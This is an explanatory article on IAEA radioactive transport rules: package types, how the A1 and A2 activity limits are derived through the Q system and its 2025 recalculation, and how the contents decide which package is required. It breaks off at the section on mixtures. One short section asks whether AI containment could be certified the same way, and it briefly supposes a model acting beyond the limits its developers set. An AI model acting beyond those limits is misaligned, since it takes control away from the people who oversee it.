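# Radioactive transport packages: standard tests, A1 and A2 contents limits, and whether AI containment could be certified the same way

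## Why radioactive material is shipped in graded packages

A radioactive transport package is a container and its radioactive contents, shipped by road, rail, sea, air or post. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes the safety rules for these packages. The current edition is *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material*, SSR-6 (Rev. 2), published in December 2025. *White Paper aims to facilitate safe and secure transport of radioactive materials* (Hunt, 2026) puts the number shipped at more than 20 million packages a year. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, gives examples ranging from smoke detectors and medical cobalt sources to fuel for nuclear power stations.

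The rules require stronger packages for contents that could do more harm if released. A small quantity of radioactive material, such as a vial of hospital tracer, may travel in a light package that a bad crash could break open, because the release would do limited harm. A large quantity, such as a load of spent reactor fuel, has to travel in a package that can withstand such a crash.

### Activity and dose

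A radionuclide is an unstable form of an element, such as cobalt-60. Its atoms decay at random, giving off radiation. Activity is the number of decays per second, measured in becquerels (Bq). One becquerel is a tiny amount, so transport specialists often use terabecquerels (TBq), each a million million becquerels.

Activity is a property of the material, while dose measures the radiation a person has received from it. Dose is the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of the body, weighted for how harmful that kind of radiation is and how sensitive the exposed organs are. It is measured in sieverts (Sv), though most doses in transport are small enough to give in millisieverts (mSv). High doses damage tissue directly, and lower doses increase the chance of cancer years later.

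The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, limits the dose from the activities it licenses to 1 mSv a year for a member of the public and 50 mSv a year for a radiation worker. For larger shipments that have a vehicle to themselves, the NRC's *Modernizing Package Certification Requirements* gives a limit of 0.1 mSv per hour two metres from the vehicle. At that rate, a person standing there would reach the yearly public limit in ten hours.

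The dose in sieverts from a given activity in becquerels depends on the radionuclide, and even more on whether the material is outside or inside the body.

Gamma rays and neutrons from a source outside the body pass through air, clothing and thin walls. A thick layer of lead, steel or concrete reduces the dose, and so does distance, because the dose rate from a small source falls with the square of the distance. The exposure ends when the person walks away. Material that someone inhales or swallows keeps irradiating the organs around it until it decays or the body gets rid of it, and those organs cannot be shielded from it. Alpha particles cannot get through the dead outer layer of the skin, but they do serious damage when they are emitted inside the body.

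A sealed capsule of cobalt-60 is dangerous to anyone who stands near it without shielding, but nobody can inhale the cobalt while the capsule is intact. Plutonium powder in a jar gives a bystander fairly little dose through the wall and becomes a grave hazard once it is in the air.

Because of this difference, the physical form of the material matters as much as the quantity. Special form radioactive material is either a solid that will not disperse or a sealed capsule containing the material, and it must pass its own impact and heat tests. For each radionuclide, the IAEA sets two activity limits for the lighter class of tested package: A1 for special form material and A2 for material that could disperse.

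### Why the package carries the burden

A shipment of a medical isotope may pass through a courier's van, an airport warehouse, an aircraft hold and a hospital loading bay within a day. Few of the people who handle it will know much about radiation, and only the package will stay with it for the whole journey.

In its advisory guide to the previous (2018) edition of the rules, the IAEA explains that relying primarily on the design and preparation of the package reduces the need for special action by the carrier. Preparation matters as much as design, because even a strong container won't protect people properly if it holds the wrong contents or its lid is badly seated. The consignor, meaning whoever readies the shipment, has to choose the right package, load it within its limits, close it properly and label it.

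The rules therefore distinguish packaging from a package. Packaging is the container with its shielding, seals and other safety parts. The contents are the radioactive material, along with any contaminated solids, liquids or gases that share the space. The package is the packaging and contents together, ready for transport. The distinction matters because regulators usually approve the design of a package, which includes its contents.

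The rules prescribe no routes for the same reason. According to the IAEA, a shipment that complies is safe enough without them, although authorities in some countries, including the United States, impose routes anyway. In the United States, a package that holds more than 3,000 times the A2 value counts as a "highway route controlled quantity", which requires route planning and an inspection before departure.

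Reliance on the package is therefore a matter of degree, and more shielding makes the package heavier. The NRC encountered this problem with microreactors, small power reactors that a truck could deliver to a disaster area. A reactor that has to move within a year of running is still intensely radioactive, and enough shielding to meet the ordinary dose-rate limit could make the package too heavy for the road. An NRC proposal open for comment until August 2026 would let the dose rate two metres from the vehicle rise to 0.5 mSv per hour for some of these shipments, provided that they fall under the routing rules and the shipper coordinates with vehicle inspectors in advance. Protection would then depend less on shielding and more on people along the route knowing about the shipment. An inspector would receive an estimated 0.586 mSv from checking one such vehicle, more than half the annual limit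 for a member of the public.

### Four aims and three levels of severity

In paragraph 104 of its regulations, the IAEA lists four requirements for a shipment. Two of them address the two ways radiation reaches people. Containment prevents the contents from escaping and being inhaled or swallowed. Control of the external dose rate protects people near an intact package.

The third aim is to prevent criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. This aim applies to fissile material, which these rules define as material containing uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 or plutonium-241. Activity is a poor guide to this danger. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but enough of it in the wrong arrangement, particularly with water around it, could start a reaction. Designers prevent this through how they build the package and arrange the material inside, and they must also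 consider how many packages may stand side by side.

The fourth aim concerns heat. Highly radioactive contents such as spent fuel produce heat as they decay, so the package has to release that heat without damaging its seals or injuring anyone who touches it.

To meet these aims, the IAEA first grades two things by the hazard of the contents: the amount of material a package may hold and the severity of the conditions its design must withstand. It then sets requirements for design, operation and maintenance. Next, it requires administrative controls, which for some designs include approval by a competent authority, the body a country designates to apply the rules. The last layer is emergency planning.

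Paragraph 106 sets out three levels of severity for transport conditions. In routine conditions, nothing goes wrong, but the package must still withstand the jolts and vibration of the vehicle. "Normal conditions", a term that can mislead newcomers, include minor mishaps, such as a package being dropped during handling or falling off a lorry. The IAEA expects most packages to continue their journey afterwards with little damage. Accident conditions cover anything more severe, up to the limit set by the tests for the package type.

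That upper limit is a choice. The accident tests for Type B packages, the kind that carries spent fuel, represent a large range of accidents on land, at sea and in the air. In its guide, the IAEA states that the tests are not meant to represent a worst case, and it asks emergency planners to prepare for reasonably foreseeable events beyond them.

The three levels are based on a distinction between exposures that are certain and exposures that are only possible. Routine transport is bound to cause some dose, and its size is predictable, so the rules limit it directly. The main defence against accidents, which may never happen, is to design the package and the procedures around it so that a release is unlikely and, if it happens, small.

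### The package types

The IAEA lists eight package types, which fall into five families. The typical contents below come mainly from WNTI's *Package Types used for Transporting Radioactive Materials*.

| Package type | Typical contents | Most severe conditions the design has to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Excepted | Very small quantities, such as a radiopharmaceutical in the post | Routine transport |
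| Industrial (IP-1, IP-2, IP-3) | Ores, low-level waste, machinery with light surface contamination | Routine transport for IP-1; minor mishaps for IP-2 and IP-3 |
| Type A | Limited quantities, such as technetium generators for medical scans | Minor mishaps |
| Type B(U) and B(M) | Large quantities, such as spent nuclear fuel or high-level waste set in glass | Severe accidents |
| Type C | Large quantities that travel by air | Severe aircraft accidents |

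The letters U and M stand for unilateral and multilateral, and indicate whether one country or several must approve the design. A package carrying fissile material or uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, must meet extra requirements on top of those for its type, because neither material has a package type of its own.

Industrial packages can hold tonnes of material because the activity is spread thinly through it or sits on surfaces that do not readily shed it, so the table does not rank packages strictly by total radioactivity. The grading is clearest in the step from Type A to Type B. As WNTI explains, the rules assume that a severe accident could damage a Type A package and release part of its contents, and they limit the contents so that the risk from such a release stays very low. Contents above that limit need a Type B package, which must survive a severe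 accident.

### How the rules become law

The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own operations, and states in operations that the agency assists. Publication alone does not make them binding on anyone else. They acquire force for others in one of two ways.

Governments can adopt the IAEA's transport regulations by reference or write the text into their own regulations, at times with small variations. The international bodies that govern each mode of transport can also adopt them, which has more force because, as the IAEA notes, it makes compliance mandatory for states. These bodies' codes cover nine classes of dangerous goods, and radioactive material is Class 7. Sea transport is covered by the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, and air transport by the Technical Instructions of the International Civil Aviation Organization. WNTI (2021) describes the Technical Instructions'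 requirements for packing, marking, labelling and documents as fully consistent with the IAEA's. Europe has separate agreements for road, rail and inland waterways, which EU law makes binding within the EU.

Each step takes time, so a shipper in late 2026 still works largely from rules modelled on the IAEA's 2018 Edition. IHMM's *Global DG Compliance Matrix 2026 Update* (2026), from a US body that certifies hazardous-materials professionals, lists the versions now in effect: the 2025 texts for European land transport, the 2025–2026 instructions for air, and Amendment 42-24 for sea, mandatory since January 2026. All of these took shape before the IAEA published its new edition in December 2025.

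The United States has been slower still. The NRC certifies the designs of Type B and fissile packages, and the Department of Transportation regulates labelling, preparation and carriage. In an August 2025 talk on the coming IAEA edition, Giantelli (2025), an NRC branch chief, told state regulators that the NRC was still trying to bring its rules into line with the 2018 edition. The commissioners approved the rule to do so on 13 April 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), after the IAEA had already replaced the 2018 edition. In May, *North American Member News April 2026* (Supko, 2026) reported that the rule had not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

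The system is designed to tolerate such delays. According to WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025), the new A1 and A2 values come with a ten-year transition, and some packages from the 1985 editions that needed no official approval may stay in use until the end of 2035. But Hunt reports that an IAEA working group counted regulatory complexity and lack of harmonisation among the main causes of delayed and refused shipments, along with public perception, insurance and carriers' reluctance. Some of these shipments are cancer treatments, which lose strength when delayed.

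### What AI containment might borrow

An engineer designing a Type B package can look up the drops and the fire it must survive before she knows what it will carry. The rules set the severity of each test in advance, but which tests apply depends partly on the contents. Some light packages undergo a crushing test in place of one of the drops, and packages carrying very large quantities of radioactive material undergo a deeper immersion test. The engineer needs to know the contents to work out other details, such as how thick the shielding must be and how much heat the package must shed, and the certificate will name the contents it covers.

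Developers of advanced AI have a containment problem too. They need to stop outsiders from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They may also need to stop the model itself from acting beyond the limits they have set. Company policies and some laws require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability. AI containment could instead follow the order used in the transport rules, where it would be built to a fixed standard, tested and approved before anyone decided which models may go inside. Which parts of the transport system are really settled before anyone knows the contents, and could AI developers copy them?

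## How the A1 and A2 activity limits are calculated

The IAEA calculates A1 and A2 for each radionuclide independently of any particular package design. It starts from a dose that a bystander might acceptably receive once in a lifetime and works back to the activity that would deliver that dose if a Type A package broke open nearby. The assumed accident is the same for every radionuclide, so one A2 of plutonium-239 is about as dangerous as one A2 of cobalt-60, although its activity in becquerels is 400 times smaller. This makes A2 a convenient unit of hazard, and the IAEA also uses it to state other limits, such as how much a Type B package may leak.

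### The assumed accident

The method is called the Q system (Q for quantity). In *Update of the Q system to derive the A1/A2 basic values*, Louis (2024) describes it on behalf of the IAEA working group that recalculated the limits for the 2025 Edition. The method assumes an accident in which a Type A package loses its shielding and seals, and some or all of its contents escape. A person then spends 30 minutes either one metre away or in a storeroom or cargo bay of 300 cubic metres (about 10 by 10 by 3 metres).

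The dose criteria for this person are an effective dose of 50 mSv and an equivalent dose to the skin of 500 mSv. Effective dose applies to the whole body and equivalent dose to a single organ. The skin criterion can be higher because skin tolerates radiation better than most organs.

When the IAEA devised the system, the annual limit for radiation workers was 50 millisieverts, but a road accident may well involve the public. Louis traces the justification for using the same figure for bystanders to a 1987 guide, in which the IAEA accepted it "on a once in a lifetime basis".

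Radiation can reach the bystander by several routes, and each route has a Q value, the activity at which the dose meets the criterion. A1 applies to special form material, which does not disperse, so it is the lower of QA and QB, the two values for radiation from outside the body. A2 applies to material that can disperse and is the lowest of all the Q values. The IAEA rounds both limits to one significant figure.

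### A formula for each route

Each formula divides a dose criterion by the dose that each becquerel in the package would cause. Most of the coefficients used to calculate that dose come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations are the basis for radiation rules in most countries.

QA covers the effective dose from outside the body, mainly from gamma rays:

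QA = 0.05 Sv ÷ (0.5 h × effective dose rate at 1 m per Bq)

Fifty millisieverts in half an hour is a rate of 100 mSv per hour, so QA is simply the activity that produces 100 mSv per hour at one metre. QB is the same calculation for the skin, where beta particles (fast electrons from the decaying atoms) usually matter more:

QB = 0.5 Sv ÷ (0.5 h × skin dose rate at 1 m per Bq)

QC covers inhalation. Somewhere between a thousandth and a hundredth of the contents becomes an aerosol fine enough to breathe, and the bystander inhales between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of that. The IAEA combines these ranges into a single figure, one millionth of the contents:

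QC = 0.05 Sv ÷ (0.000001 × inhalation dose per Bq)

The dose here is a committed dose, the total that the material will deliver over the years it stays in the body.

The calculation depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, but the evidence for it is thin. Maietta, Haddad and Avila (2022) note in *How Efficient Are Monte Carlo Calculations Together With the Q-System* that data on breathable aerosols from accidents are sparse and cover few materials. An early draft of the Q system had a higher figure. Its designers assumed that 1% of the contents spread through the 300-cubic-metre room, where the bystander breathed 0.72 cubic metres an hour and the ventilation changed the air four times an hour. In an assessment for the NRC, *Review of "Q System of Limits for Type A Package Contents"*, Randolph and Eckerman (1982) corrected the arithmetic and got an intake of about five millionths of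 the contents. By the same arithmetic, an intake of one millionth corresponds to a release of about 0.2%, which is towards the lower end of the range the IAEA assumes.

QD covers contamination of the hands. One per cent of the contents spreads evenly over a square metre, and someone handles the debris without gloves. The hands pick up a tenth of that concentration, or a thousandth of the contents per square metre of skin, and stay dirty for five hours:

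QD (skin) = 0.5 Sv ÷ (0.001 per m² × 5 h × skin dose rate per Bq/m²)

The person may also swallow some of it. If everything on 10 square centimetres of skin ends up in the mouth over a day, the intake is again one millionth of the contents:

QD (ingestion) = 0.05 Sv ÷ (0.000001 × ingestion dose per Bq)

QE replaces QD for noble gases such as argon and krypton, which the body hardly absorbs but which can surround a person. All the gas escapes into the room, and the ventilation gradually clears it. Averaged over the half-hour, the concentration is the same as if the gas had filled 694 cubic metres of still air:

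QE = dose criterion × 694 m³ ÷ (0.5 h × dose rate per Bq/m³)

Standing in a cloud of argon-41 is worse than standing a metre from the same activity in a capsule, so its QE (0.32 TBq) is lower than its QA (0.86 TBq). Rounded, these give an A2 of 0.3 TBq and an A1 of 0.9 TBq.

### Cobalt-60 and americium-241

Cobalt-60, which hospitals and sterilisation plants use as a gamma source, has equal A1 and A2 limits. The two limits for americium-241, the source in many smoke detectors, differ by a factor of 20,000. The coefficients and results in this table come from Louis.

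| | Cobalt-60 | Americium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dose rate at 1 m (Sv/h per Bq) | 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Inhalation dose (Sv per Bq) | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QA, external, whole body (TBq) | 0.44 | 51 |
| QB, external, skin (TBq) | 2.7 | 290 |
| QC, inhalation (TBq) | 0.85 | 0.0017 |
| QD, skin contamination (TBq) | 1.1 | 35 |
| QD, ingestion (TBq) | 16 | 0.85 |
| A1 (TBq) | 0.4 | 40 |
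| A2 (TBq) | 0.4 | 0.002 |

For cobalt-60, QA is 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 2.3 × 10⁻¹³), or about 4.4 × 10¹¹ Bq (0.44 TBq). None of the other routes gives a lower figure, including those that arise only if the cobalt disperses. The gamma dose therefore determines both A1 and A2, which round to 0.4 TBq.

Americium-241 emits mostly alpha particles, with only weak gamma rays. Its QA is 51 TBq, which the IAEA reduces to 40 TBq, the maximum for any A1 or A2 value that is not unlimited. The inhalation limit is 0.05 ÷ (10⁻⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻⁵), or about 1.7 × 10⁹ Bq, which rounds to an A2 of 0.002 TBq.

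The gap comes from two differences that multiply together. Per becquerel, americium gives a bystander about 115 times less external dose than cobalt, but about 490 times more dose when inhaled. Standing beside an unshielded cobalt source for half an hour does about twice as much harm as inhaling a millionth of it. With americium, inhaling a millionth of the source does 29,000 times as much harm as standing beside it for half an hour. Sealing americium in a capsule that passes the special form tests therefore raises the Type A package limit by a factor of 20,000, while sealing cobalt the same way does not raise its limit.

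### Decay products and the 10-day rule

Many radionuclides decay into others that are also radioactive, and a sample can become more hazardous during transport as these products build up. For example, the gamma rays associated with caesium-137 come from its decay product barium-137m, which has a half-life of two and a half minutes. By Louis's figures, QA would be 1,620 TBq for caesium-137 alone and is 1.9 TBq with the barium included.

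The IAEA handles decay products through the 10-day rule. If a decay product has a half-life shorter than 10 days and shorter than its parent's, the parent's limit accounts for its radiation. The calculation assumes that the two are in equilibrium, meaning their activities keep a steady ratio, so the shipper measures only the parent. For other mixtures, the shipper divides the activity of each radionuclide by its limit and adds the fractions. The total for a Type A package may not exceed one.

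The two methods should agree. Five terabecquerels of caesium-137 in equilibrium contain about 4.7 TBq of barium-137m, whose own QA is 1.8 TBq. Adding the fractions and dividing 5 by 1.9 both give about 2.6 times the permitted quantity.

The rule dates from 1973, when the IAEA allowed for journeys of up to 50 days. In that time, a decay product with a 10-day half-life reaches about 97% of its equilibrium level if the parent is long-lived, so assuming equilibrium was sensible. The approximation fits less well for a medical isotope that reaches the hospital within hours of leaving the reactor, because the limit includes decay products that have not yet had time to form.

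The rule can also understate the hazard. Strontium-90 decays into yttrium-90, so a shipper can usually infer the amount of yttrium by measuring only the strontium. But a reactor can also make yttrium-90 directly. If someone adds that to the package, the shipper may leave it out of the sum, assuming the strontium's limit covers it.

The working group considered listing every radionuclide alone and leaving shippers to calculate the limits for their mixtures. That would be more accurate, but each shipper would have to find the moment in the journey when the mixture was most hazardous, a step the IAEA's table had made unnecessary for more than 50 years. The group kept the rule in its proposed table and suggested allowing the alternative under extra safety conditions. The IAEA's 2025 Edition keeps the rule, and a footnote lists the decay products included in each limit.

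### From toxicity groups to the Q system

In the first edition of its rules, in 1961, the IAEA sorted radionuclides into three groups by how toxic they were inside the body, rather than setting a limit for each one. It moved to eight groups in 1964 and seven in 1967. Grouping by internal toxicity was crude and considered only the harm from material that people take in, so it was a poor guide to the danger of a sealed gamma source.

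In 1973 the IAEA gave each radionuclide its own A1 and A2. These limits were based on a bystander who stood three metres away for three hours and could receive up to 30 mSv. In 1981 Macdonald and Goldfinch proposed the Q system, which changed these figures to half an hour at one metre and 50 mSv.

Randolph and Eckerman showed that this drastic-looking change hardly mattered for gamma rays. The old assumptions allowed a source that gave 90 mSv per hour at one metre, and the new ones allowed 100. The reviewers thought it would be more realistic to assume four hours at three metres, then five minutes at one metre to recover the source, which would allow 95. Distance and time largely cancel out, so the gamma limits do not depend much on the accident scenario assumed.

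Beta limits depend more on the assumed exposure scenario. Air absorbs beta particles, and most of those with energies below 0.8 million electronvolts (MeV) cannot travel three metres. In the reviewers' scenario, such particles reach the bystander only during the five minutes at close range, a sixth of the time assumed in the Q system. The IAEA kept the half-hour at one metre, which is more cautious for these radionuclides.

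The reviewers also found that the draft formula for noble gases wrongly gave an infinite average concentration at the instant of release. Correcting this would raise QE by a factor of about 1.75. The formula now in use, which uses a figure of 694 cubic metres, gives the same average as their correction.

The IAEA adopted the Q system in the 1985 edition of its transport regulations and updated the A1 and A2 values in 1996 with newer ICRP data. The values then stayed almost unchanged for nearly 30 years.

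### The 2025 recalculation

*Review of the A1 and A2 values* (Louis, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that four radiation-safety bodies from France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom decided in September 2013 to set up a group to review the method. The ICRP had replaced much of the data behind the 1996 values, and some countries wanted limits for radionuclides missing from the table.

More awkwardly, the group could not always reproduce the published limits. It used the old method to recalculate A1 for 15 radionuclides whose A1 was going to fall significantly, and seven of the results did not match the official figures. Calcium-47 had an official A1 of 3 TBq, but the old method gave 0.7 TBq and the new one gives 0.8 TBq. The official limit, which included calcium-47's decay product, was higher than the limit for calcium-47 alone would have been. This makes no sense, because adding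 a second source of radiation cannot make a sample safer. Some of the dose coefficients in the IAEA's guide also seemed to have been "calculated backwards" from the Q values they were meant to produce.

The group replaced most of the old equations for external dose and skin contamination with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer follows a large number of particles and records what happens to each. For QA and QB, the particles start from a point, pass through half a millimetre of steel and cross a metre of air. The group simulated each type of particle over a range of energies, then combined the results with each radionuclide's known emissions to get its dose rate. The method can produce limits for all 1,252 radionuclides in the ICRP's data, and the simulations don't need to be repeated when the ICRP revises those data.

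Group members ran the calculations with different simulation programs, and their results mostly agreed to within 10%. The main exception was the skin dose from alpha particles of 5 to 6.5 MeV, which only just reach the sensitive layer of the skin. The group used the highest result for that dose. This did not affect A2, because another exposure route sets a lower limit for radionuclides that emit only these alpha particles.

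Simulation also let the group count every kind of radiation at once. The old QA covered little besides gamma and X-rays, and the old QB covered only beta particles. The new values include neutrons, positrons and the secondary radiation that particles produce in the steel. For alpha emitters, the group added the neutrons and gamma rays produced when alpha particles strike a light element. It assumed the element was beryllium, which produces the highest dose.

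The new method also treats shielding differently. The old one allowed for some remaining shielding, from debris or the source's own capsule, but only against beta particles. It assumed the equivalent of 0.2 mm of steel, a 1973 assumption about strontium-90 that the IAEA then applied to every radionuclide. The group examined real sources and found that the thinnest capsules were mostly 0.4 to 0.6 mm thick. *The Effect of Shielding on A1 and A2 values* (Brown and Cabianca, 2019) describes how simulation made it possible to treat shielding the same way for gamma rays and beta particles. This raised the limits most for weak gamma emitters, because even half a millimetre of steel stops a good part of their radiation.

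By Louis's count, the recalculation lowered 8.7% of A1 values and 18.5% of A2 values. Some changes were very large. The A2 of lead-212, which is of interest for cancer treatment, fell from 0.2 TBq to 0.0009 TBq, so some medical shipments will need stronger packages.

The limit for lead-212 fell because of the dose from skin contamination. The old method ignored alpha particles when calculating that dose, since most stop in the dead outer layer of skin. But one of lead-212's decay products, polonium-212, emits alpha particles of 8.79 MeV, with enough energy to reach the living cells beneath. Other limits rose, including the A2 of thorium-231, which went from 0.02 TBq to 1 TBq. The IAEA has adopted the new thorium-231 value.

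### Figures with no calculation behind them

Several numbers in the Q system are conventions. The best known is the 40 TBq ceiling on A1 and A2, which began as a round 1,000 curies (an older unit of activity). Beta particles produce X-rays, called bremsstrahlung, as they slow down in shielding. The designers of the earlier system could not calculate the dose from these X-rays, so they capped the activity instead.

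Randolph and Eckerman wrote in 1982 that the ceiling was based on historical precedent and had no rational justification. The IAEA recognised in the 1990s that it was arbitrary but kept it. The original reason for the ceiling no longer applies, because the working group's simulations now include bremsstrahlung. The group still kept it as a general limit on what a package of this kind should hold.

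For weak emitters, the ceiling replaces the accident calculation. Carbon-14, for example, has a QA of 69,000 TBq but an A1 of 40 TBq. The ceiling makes these limits stricter than the accident calculation requires, so shippers can put somewhat less in each package, but it does not endanger anyone.

The old treatment of alpha emitters is harder to defend. Their direct radiation is usually weak, so the IAEA did not calculate QA for them in the usual way. In 1973 it set A1 at 1,000 times the inhalation limit. In 1985 it raised the multiplier to 10,000, partly because special form sources had a good transport record and partly to offset new data-based reductions, of up to a factor of ten, in many of the inhalation limits.

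The dose from a sealed capsule does not depend on inhalation, so multiplying the inhalation limit by any fixed number was bound to give a poor A1. The old limits for americium-241 are an example, with an A1 of 10 TBq and an A2 of 0.001 TBq. Randolph and Eckerman had objected to the draft's factor of 1,000 and suggested a flat 0.8 TBq, which they admitted was also arbitrary. The working group dropped the factor and calculated the external dose directly, which raised americium-241's A1 to 40 TBq.

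The IAEA also assumes that nobody will inhale more than 10 milligrams of dust in the accident, which is why some isotopes have an "unlimited" A2. Uranium-238 has a QC of 0.0025 TBq, close to that of americium-241, but it decays so slowly that 0.0025 TBq of it weighs about 200 kg. To receive a dose of 50 mSv, someone would have to inhale a millionth of that, or 0.2 grams. This is more than the assumed maximum, so uranium-238 has no A2 limit.

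Louis found no documented source for the 10-milligram figure. The working group's best guess was that it came from the 1961 edition, which described a hypothetical "extremely dusty atmosphere" with 10 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. A person breathing normally or heavily in such air for half an hour would inhale 6 to 12 milligrams. The guess is plausible, and the group kept the figure.

The origin of the default limits, which apply to radionuclides with no entry in the table, is also unknown. These limits can be extremely strict. Maietta and colleagues cite terbium-149, an alpha emitter being studied for cancer treatment. Under the default, a Type A package could carry 0.00009 TBq, less than a laboratory would need to treat a series of mice. The limit calculated for terbium-149 itself is 0.8 TBq, nearly 9,000 times higher. The working group set its new defaults by calculating limits for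 all the radionuclides in the ICRP's data and using the most restrictive result in each class.

### Testing the assumptions

Some of the simplifications turn out to be harmless, such as leaving out the dose to the eye. The original system included a criterion of 150 mSv for the lens but did not use it, on the grounds that the skin would always reach its limit first. The working group checked this with a criterion of 250 mSv, half the single dose at which the ICRP sees a risk of cataract, and found that the dose to the lens did not determine any A1 or A2 value.

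The IAEA had left ingestion out of its calculations because it wrongly assumed that inhalation would always give a lower limit. The group calculated both and found that ingestion gave the lower limit for 70 isotopes. For nearly all of them, another exposure route gave an even lower limit, so the error affected the A2 of only two, iodine-125 and iodine-129. Iodine-129 had been unlimited and now has a proposed A2 of 0.5 TBq.

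Rounding the limits to one significant figure has a modest effect on the dose, but it means that 50 mSv is not a guaranteed maximum. For example, the A2 of americium-241 rounds up from 0.0017 to 0.002 TBq, and the inhalation formula gives a dose of 58 mSv for a package loaded to that limit.

The direction of the radiation matters about as much. The group used ICRP coefficients for radiation arriving evenly from all sides, although someone beside a broken package would receive it mostly from one direction. The dose rate would be up to 30% higher for a person turning around near the source. A 30% increase would lower cobalt-60's QA from 0.44 to 0.34 TBq and its limits from 0.4 to 0.3 TBq. The group accepted the simpler geometry partly because the ICRP does not publish coefficients for every particle in the other geometries. The group also used adult inhalation coefficients and considered separate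 ones for children overly conservative.

The most serious weakness is that the Q system treats each exposure route separately. A bystander could stand near the source, breathe the dust and touch the debris, and the doses would add up. The IAEA's guide dismissed this as relevant to relatively few radionuclides. The working group tested this claim by adding the doses from all the routes and found a significant effect on A2 values. Neither the group's proposed table nor the limits the IAEA adopted include the sum.

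For cobalt-60, adding the external, inhalation and ingestion doses by the group's method gives a limit of 0.29 TBq, which would round to 0.3 TBq. The present A2 is 0.4 TBq, so a person exposed by all three routes to a package holding that amount would receive about 70 mSv. For americium-241, adding the doses barely changes the limit, because inhalation accounts for practically the whole dose.

The combined effective dose comes from at most three routes, so apart from rounding it cannot exceed three times the criterion, or 150 mSv. A person would receive that much only if they met the pessimistic assumptions for every route and the radionuclide were about equally dangerous by all three. Not adding the routes together is therefore tolerable for most contents, although it means that A2 limits only the dose by each route and not the total.

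The working group updated the data but kept the accident scenario because it judged the scenario reasonable. In it, a package is severely damaged and a bystander stays close by for half an hour. The Q system has to represent severe accidents in general, so more precise assumptions about where someone stands or which way they face would add little.

The group also found newer support for the 50 mSv criterion, so it no longer depends on an old limit for workers. The ICRP's 2007 recommendations give a range of 20 to 100 mSv for the highest doses that planners should accept in an emergency. Both 50 mSv and the 70 mSv from cobalt-60 by all three routes fall near the middle of that range, but the theoretical maximum of 150 mSv exceeds it.

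## How the contents decide which package is required

A consignor chooses the package type by comparing the contents with activity limits, most of them multiples of A1 or A2. To do this, the consignor must know which radionuclides are present, the activity of each, and whether the material is special form or could disperse.

The table shows the main limits from the IAEA's 2025 Edition for three radionuclides. A terabecquerel is 1,000 gigabecquerels (GBq), a gigabecquerel is 1,000 megabecquerels (MBq), and a megabecquerel is 1,000 kilobecquerels (kBq).

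| Upper limit for | Americium-241 | Cobalt-60 | Actinium-225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt consignment | 10 kBq | 100 kBq | 10 kBq |
| Excepted package, liquid (0.0001 A2) | 200 kBq | 40 MBq | 70 kBq |
| Excepted package, dispersible solid (0.001 A2) | 2 MBq | 400 MBq | 700 kBq |
| Type A, dispersible (A2) | 2 GBq | 0.4 TBq | 0.7 GBq |
| Type A, special form (A1) | 40 TBq | 0.4 TBq | 4 TBq |
| Type B by air, dispersible (3,000 A2) | 6 TBq | 1,200 TBq | 2.1 TBq |
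| Type B by air, special form | 200 TBq | 1,200 TBq | 70 TBq |

### Exempt material and excepted packages

Some material is not radioactive enough for the transport rules to apply. The IAEA sets two exemption values for each radionuclide, one for the activity per gram and one for the total activity in a consignment. Its rules cover only material that exceeds both. For cobalt-60 the values are 10 Bq per gram and 100 kBq. A lorryload of rubble with 5 Bq of cobalt-60 in each gram can therefore travel as ordinary goods, and so can a pinhead-sized source of 50 kBq.

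Material that exceeds both values may still qualify for an excepted package, which needs no drop or fire test. The limit is 0.001 A2 for a loose solid and 0.0001 A2 for a liquid, presumably because liquids escape more easily. If a package with 0.001 A2 broke open in the accident assumed by the Q system, the bystander would receive about a thousandth of the dose criterion, or 0.05 mSv, so testing the package would add little protection.

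The dose rate at the surface of an excepted package may not exceed 0.005 mSv per hour, and the activity limits are ten times lower for anything sent by post. The Radiation Safety Institute of Canada advises consignors to check whether they can use an excepted package even when the contents would qualify for Type A, because the paperwork and labelling are simpler.

A household smoke detector might contain 37 kBq of americium-241. This is above the 10 kBq exemption value, so a manufacturer cannot ship it as ordinary goods. But instruments have higher limits than loose material, at 0.01 A2 per item and A2 per package. To qualify for these limits, the detector must completely enclose the americium in non-radioactive parts, and the dose rate 10 centimetres from the unpackaged detector may not exceed 0.1 mSv per hour.

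The item limit for americium is 20 MBq, about 540 times the amount in the detector. By activity alone, one excepted package could hold 54,000 detectors, or 5,400 if sent by post. The IAEA rules don't apply to the detector after its sale to a householder, because they exclude authorised consumer products once sold to the end user.

### Type A, Type B and the limits for aircraft

Contents above the excepted limits go in a Type A package if they are within A1 or A2, and otherwise in a Type B package. The IAEA sets no general activity limit for Type B packages that travel by land or sea. Each design has its own limit, which appears in its certificate.

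A 200 TBq cobalt-60 source for a hospital radiotherapy machine, for example, is a sealed capsule that has passed the special form tests, so A1 applies. Its activity is 500 times the A1 of 0.4 TBq, so it needs a Type B package. Without shielding, it would give someone one metre away about 46 Sv per hour, enough to kill them in less than ten minutes.

For air transport, the IAEA limits a Type B package to 3,000 A2 of dispersible material, or to 3,000 A1 or 100,000 A2 of special form material, whichever is lower. Larger quantities have to go in a Type C package or travel by land or sea. The exception is "low dispersible" material, a class of solids with its own tests, for which the certificate sets the limit. The cobalt source is well below its air limit of 1,200 TBq, so it would be allowed on an aircraft in a Type B package, although the shielding might make the package too heavy.

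The 100,000 A2 limit matters most for alpha emitters. Sealing americium in a special form capsule raises the limit for a Type A package by a factor of 20,000, but it raises the air limit for a Type B package only from 6 to 200 TBq, a factor of about 33. This is probably because an air crash severe enough to break open a Type B package could also break the capsule, and the americium would then disperse like any other powder.

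### Mixtures

Many packages contain several radionuclides, and some contain both special form and dispersible material. Paragraph 430 of the IAEA regulations applies the sum of fractions to both forms together:

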